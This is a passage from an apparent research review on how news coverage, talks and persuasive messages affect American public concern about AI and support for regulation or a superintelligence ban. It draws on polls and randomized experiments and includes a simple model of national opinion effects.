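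The rise in opposition to data centres has the same problem. Between Annenberg's two surveys, residents saw new building sites, protesters organised in dozens of states, and the subject spread through election campaigns. In an Associated Press poll, the share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That increase is probably real, because even if each figure had a margin of error of six points, the margin on the difference would be about 8.5 points. The increase could come from news about water and electricity, from Democratic politicians' speeches or from people's own bills.

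People were also using AI more. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. Annenberg found that regular users viewed AI more favourably than other people did. If using AI makes people like it, something else must have outweighed that effect, because opinion got worse over the year. But it may be that people who already liked AI used it more, in which case growing use would have had little effect on opinion.

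The flat results of 2026 are also hard to interpret. A frightening story and a useful new product could have moved people in opposite directions and left the average unchanged. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have reassured some Republicans while Coxon alarmed some Democrats. So the lack of a clear rise in September is evidence against a large lasting effect on general attitudes, but the coverage may still have influenced some people.

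### Do people who follow AI news worry more?

Comparing people who follow the news closely with people who don't might separate the effect of coverage from the effect of events, since both groups live through the same events. The Annenberg survey came closest to this. It asked people how much they had heard, read or seen about AI, and how often they had used it. When both measures were considered together, more frequent use predicted a less negative view of AI's effect on the country, but how much a person had heard made no detectable difference.

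People who used AI less were more likely to expect its impact to be negative. In the summer, 54% of those who hadn't used it in the past month expected this, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for party, age, sex, education, income, race and religion.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But people can overestimate how much they know, and knowing about AI isn't the same as seeing news about it. The group that claimed the most knowledge also had the largest share who were very excited about AI, at 12%, so its members may have held stronger views, both positive and negative.

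Neither comparison can establish how news affects people, because people choose how much of it to follow. Someone who is already afraid of AI may click on every story about it, which would make news seem to cause fear even if it had no effect. Someone who works with AI may read just as much and be optimistic. If both kinds of reader are common, their views could cancel out and produce Annenberg's finding of no visible link between exposure and worry.

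Age and AI use also complicate the comparison. In Annenberg's summer survey, 89% of people under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69% of those aged 65 and over, and the younger group was also more pessimistic. Among heavy users, 91% had heard that much, compared with 53% of non-users. A simple comparison of people who had heard a lot about AI with people who had heard little would therefore partly compare young with old, and users with non-users. Researchers can adjust for factors they have measured, as Annenberg did, but not for ones they haven't, such as an anxious temperament or having a friend in the industry.

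People's reports of their own exposure are also unreliable, and "heard, read, or seen" covers advertisements and conversations as well as journalism, with no distinction between a story about extinction and one about a new phone. By this measure, exposure didn't grow during the period Annenberg studied, since 78% of respondents said they had heard at least a moderate amount in the spring and 76% in the summer. Annenberg's finding that general views of AI were stable is therefore weak evidence about what happens when coverage surges.

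## What do experiments show about the power of news and messages to change minds?

Alarming messages about AI usually make people a little more worried about it, at least immediately afterwards. Their effect on support for policy is less predictable, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether a message makes people more willing to ban superintelligence.

In the most reliable experiments, researchers choose at random who sees a message. This lets them separate the message's effect from the effects of other events, which they can't do by comparing polls taken before and after a burst of coverage.

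### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction stories draw attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

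Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms, such as biased decisions, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines differed in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various problems, or to be capable of causing them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had read about extinction rated existential risks 0.28 points higher than the control group did in February and 0.25 points higher in June, or 6% to 7% of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 10 in June, the shift was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the length, and it could have been due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in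 advance, and at the usual threshold, three or four of those would seem to be confirmed even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction thought these harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which would support the complaint, but they also thought them more likely, by 0.36 points. Neither result was clear after the correction, and each nearly disappeared or reversed in the larger June experiment.

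These results concern only individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments do not show how extinction stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Longer reading and live debate

People who read more than headlines may change their views more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI, the fear closest to the argument for a ban.

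The change in views of AI's effect on society is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and thinking about AI for half an hour could change some people's views whatever they read. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change in those answers.

Another 718 people in the same study read more neutral articles. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as "thinks", and others avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views, so a journalist's choice of subject probably matters more than whether the article makes AI sound human.

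Live debate also produced a modest change. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with a moderator and the audience for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among the 89 people who answered questions both before and after, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

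The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed the most, raising their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. The average estimate among the ten who called themselves experts fell by 4 points, though only two of them changed their answers.

The study had no comparison group, Soares co-wrote the paper, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him. These factors should have made the talk look more persuasive than it was, yet 61% of the audience gave the same answer before and after it. The survey offered only seven broad ranges, so some of those people may have changed their minds slightly within a range.

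A short written argument seems to do less. AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, tested arguments about AI risk on the American public and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In the main poll, 500 people estimated the risk before and after reading one argument. Afterward, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 points.

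### Does concern become support for a policy?

In a survey in seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This doesn't show that frightening someone will change their view of regulation, because people who already distrust companies or new technology may both fear AI and want rules for it.

Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI governance in one of their experiments, but their article discusses only the results on perceived risks and benefits. The best published evidence on policy comes from an experiment about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read a fictional politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about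 AI and automation, or to read nothing.

Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement, which described both benefits and dangers, raised it by 4 points. Opposing arguments therefore reduced the effect of the pessimistic message but did not cancel it. Each statement also included promises of particular policies, so some readers may have responded to those rather than to the description of AI.

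The statements did not make people more willing to act. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness to sign a petition on AI by about 3 points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. A message that raises support in a survey may therefore do little to help a campaign that needs people to write to their representatives.

Making a danger feel personal does not guarantee support for a policy either. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two subjects other than AI. Participants spent several minutes writing, with an AI system's help, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In one experiment with 1,007 people, the imagined failure was cuts to medical training that delayed a specialist appointment by 14 months. In another with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites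 that disrupted daily life.

The exercise made both problems feel closer than writing about something unrelated did, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.80 is large for such an experiment. But support for science funding rose by only 0.10 standard deviations, which could be chance, while support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67. The researchers asked different policy questions in the two experiments, which may explain some of the difference. They had also expected a larger effect for satellite security because it divides people less.

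Few people know much about a ban on superintelligence, so it is currently more like satellite security. In the science funding experiment, policy views changed among people who knew little about the subject but hardly changed among the rest. If the ban becomes a familiar dispute between the parties, messages about it may become less effective.

The closest thing to a test of messages about a pause is the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey. Replacing the case for a pause with the critics' case in the question lowered support by only three points. A single sentence in a survey question is a much weaker message than an interview or a long article, but the small difference doesn't suggest that views on a pause are easy to change.

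| Study | Message | Effect on concern | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines about extinction | Up 0.25 to 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 | Not in the article |
| Hou and colleagues | Three articles about catastrophe, no control group | More negative about AI's effect on society; unclear on loss of control | No question on a ban or pause |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Talk and debate, no control group | Risk estimate up 6 points | No question on a ban or pause |
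| AI Impacts | One short argument | Risk estimate up about 1.3 points | No question on a ban or pause |
| Battiston and colleagues | Political statement on AI and jobs | Pessimistic version: mentions of job losses up 12 points | Pessimistic version: demand for intervention up 6.7 points |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Personal story about a subject other than AI | Problem felt closer, by 0.80 to 0.90 standard deviations | Up 0.10 (could be chance) and 0.67 standard deviations |

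### Experts, China and medical cures

Citing eminent people who fear AI, as campaigners often do, has had discouraging results in the few tests of it. Of the ten arguments for AI risk that AI Impacts tried, the one based on expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. It cited experts' estimates of the risk of extinction, such as 5%. The median respondent had already put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 11%, so the lower figure may have reassured people. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking could also be due to chance.

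The message-testing firm Engagious reports a similar result in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups from July and August in which people continuously rated a message as they heard it. In July, warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

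This fits the idea that a real incident persuades people better than a prediction does. But Engagious published no figures and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting the danger sounded like science fiction, so the improvement may not have come from the incident alone.

A message that persuades people on its own may work less well in a debate, where they also hear objections. In a tiny early poll, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument for AI risk. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards and only seven raised them. When the group removed the objections from later polls, estimates rose on average.

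Engagious also tested a script against regulation. Participants did not believe many of its claims about AI's benefits for health, food production and the economy. However, the script may not have been the strongest argument against safety rules, since the firm was looking for the best case for them. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

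*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race. It concluded that warning people about the dangers requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for a ban, by telling a random half of respondents that China might continue AI development or that a ban could delay medical treatments.

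### Why campaigners' message tests are weaker evidence

Groups that want stricter rules on AI run tests to choose their messages. This is a sensible way to plan a campaign, but the tests usually don't measure whether the messages change people's opinions.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked lowest.

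The ranking shows which messages people prefer. A message can rank last and still increase concern, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did, or rank first because it repeats what people already think. The ranking also depends on the wording of just three messages per theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the ranking of the whole mental health theme.

People are not good at judging what persuades them. AI Impacts tested real arguments for AI risk alongside a dummy argument claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found the dummy more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk.

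Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even less reliable, because participants can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, reported that after about three minutes with educational material, 79% of the people in his pilot study said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. When AI Impacts instead asked people for an estimate before and after presenting an argument, only 20% raised their estimate.

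Campaign groups can also choose which tests to publish. The university teams that registered their hypotheses in advance could still emphasise their favourite findings, but readers can check what the teams had planned to test.

### How large are such effects usually, and how long do they last?

Political messages usually change opinions by a small amount, and less when people already have firm views. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 1% of the scale.

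Newspaper opinion articles can have a larger effect. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018) that reading one moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is 8% of the scale, slightly more than the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on the perceived risk of catastrophe. The articles gave reasons for policies that many readers had probably not thought about much, and many people have probably not thought much about a ban on superintelligence either.

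The effect of the opinion articles was still detectable a month later, but the effects of television advertising can fade much faster. In 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomly choose when its television ads would start in different parts of the state. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw interviewed about 1,000 voters a day and, in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), reported strong effects that faded quickly.

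No published follow-up appears to show how long any of the effects on views of AI lasted. Most of these experiments also used text, whereas Jacob Coxon's warning reached many people through television. In June 2026 researchers ran a registered experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions and measured their support for regulating AI. Its results do not seem to have been published yet.

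Research on a climate documentary suggests that video can raise concern without changing behaviour much. In 2010, the psychologist Jessica Nolan found that watching *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film, increased viewers' concern and their willingness to cut emissions. A month later, that willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

### What one interview could do to national opinion

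A message that works well on its audience can still leave national opinion almost unchanged. If everyone who misses the message keeps the same view, the lasting change in national support is

share of adults reached × change among those reached × share of the change that lasts

Suppose, for illustration, that an interview raises support for a ban by 4 percentage points among its viewers, 10% of adults see it, and half the effect lasts. National support would then rise by a lasting 0.2 points (0.10 × 4 × 0.5).

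An ordinary poll could not detect a change of 0.2 points. To distinguish it from chance, a pollster would need two simple random samples of about 480,000 people each. Even if every adult in the country saw the interview, the lasting change would be 2 points, less than half the smallest change that Quinnipiac's polls in March and September 2026 could have detected. So the flat polls after Coxon's warning don't rule out that interviews persuaded a fair number of their viewers.

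Repetition could increase the total effect. Suppose the same 10% of adults see a similar interview every month, each interview adds 4 points of support, and half of the total effect fades before the next one. Support among these viewers would be 4 points higher after the first interview, 6 after the second and 7 after the third. It would approach a limit of 8 points, which would raise national support by up to 0.8 points. In practice, later interviews would probably add less because viewers would have heard the arguments before.

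Sharing spreads a message to people who never saw the original. If another 30% of adults heard about the first interview from friends or social media and moved by 1 point each, that would add 0.3 points to the interview's immediate national effect of 0.4 points. But a story can change as people pass it on, and some will hear about it from someone mocking it.

Politicians' reactions could matter more than the interview, since they can keep a subject in the news for months and voters often follow their party's leaders on unfamiliar issues. These reactions could raise or lower support for a ban. If Trump's dismissal of the warnings lowered support by 2 points among 30% of adults, national support would fall by 0.6 points, which is more than the interview's immediate effect.

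### What experiments leave out

Experiments can overstate a message's power because participants have agreed to pay attention. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, but outside an experiment, newspaper readers can skim and television viewers can change the channel. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson showed in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013) that partisan news programmes had weaker effects when viewers could watch entertainment instead.

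Researchers also tend to ask for opinions soon after people receive the message. In the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated a political issue from 0 to 100, read a message or talked to an AI model, and immediately rated the issue again. Asking the same question twice in one session may also lead people to change their answer because they think they should.

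The effect of a message also depends on when opponents reply. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that competing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one. Someone who watched Coxon's interview in September and then saw an advertisement about China's progress in AI just before voting may have been thinking mainly about China.

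In other ways, experiments may understate what the news can do. A participant who reads five headlines from an unfamiliar source doesn't see friends sharing them, senators discussing them on television or an Anthropic manager confirming that the warning is correct. A single session also doesn't reproduce years of hearing about AI from a trusted newspaper or presenter. When a story dominates the news, people in the control group have often already heard it, so the experiment measures only what one more exposure adds.
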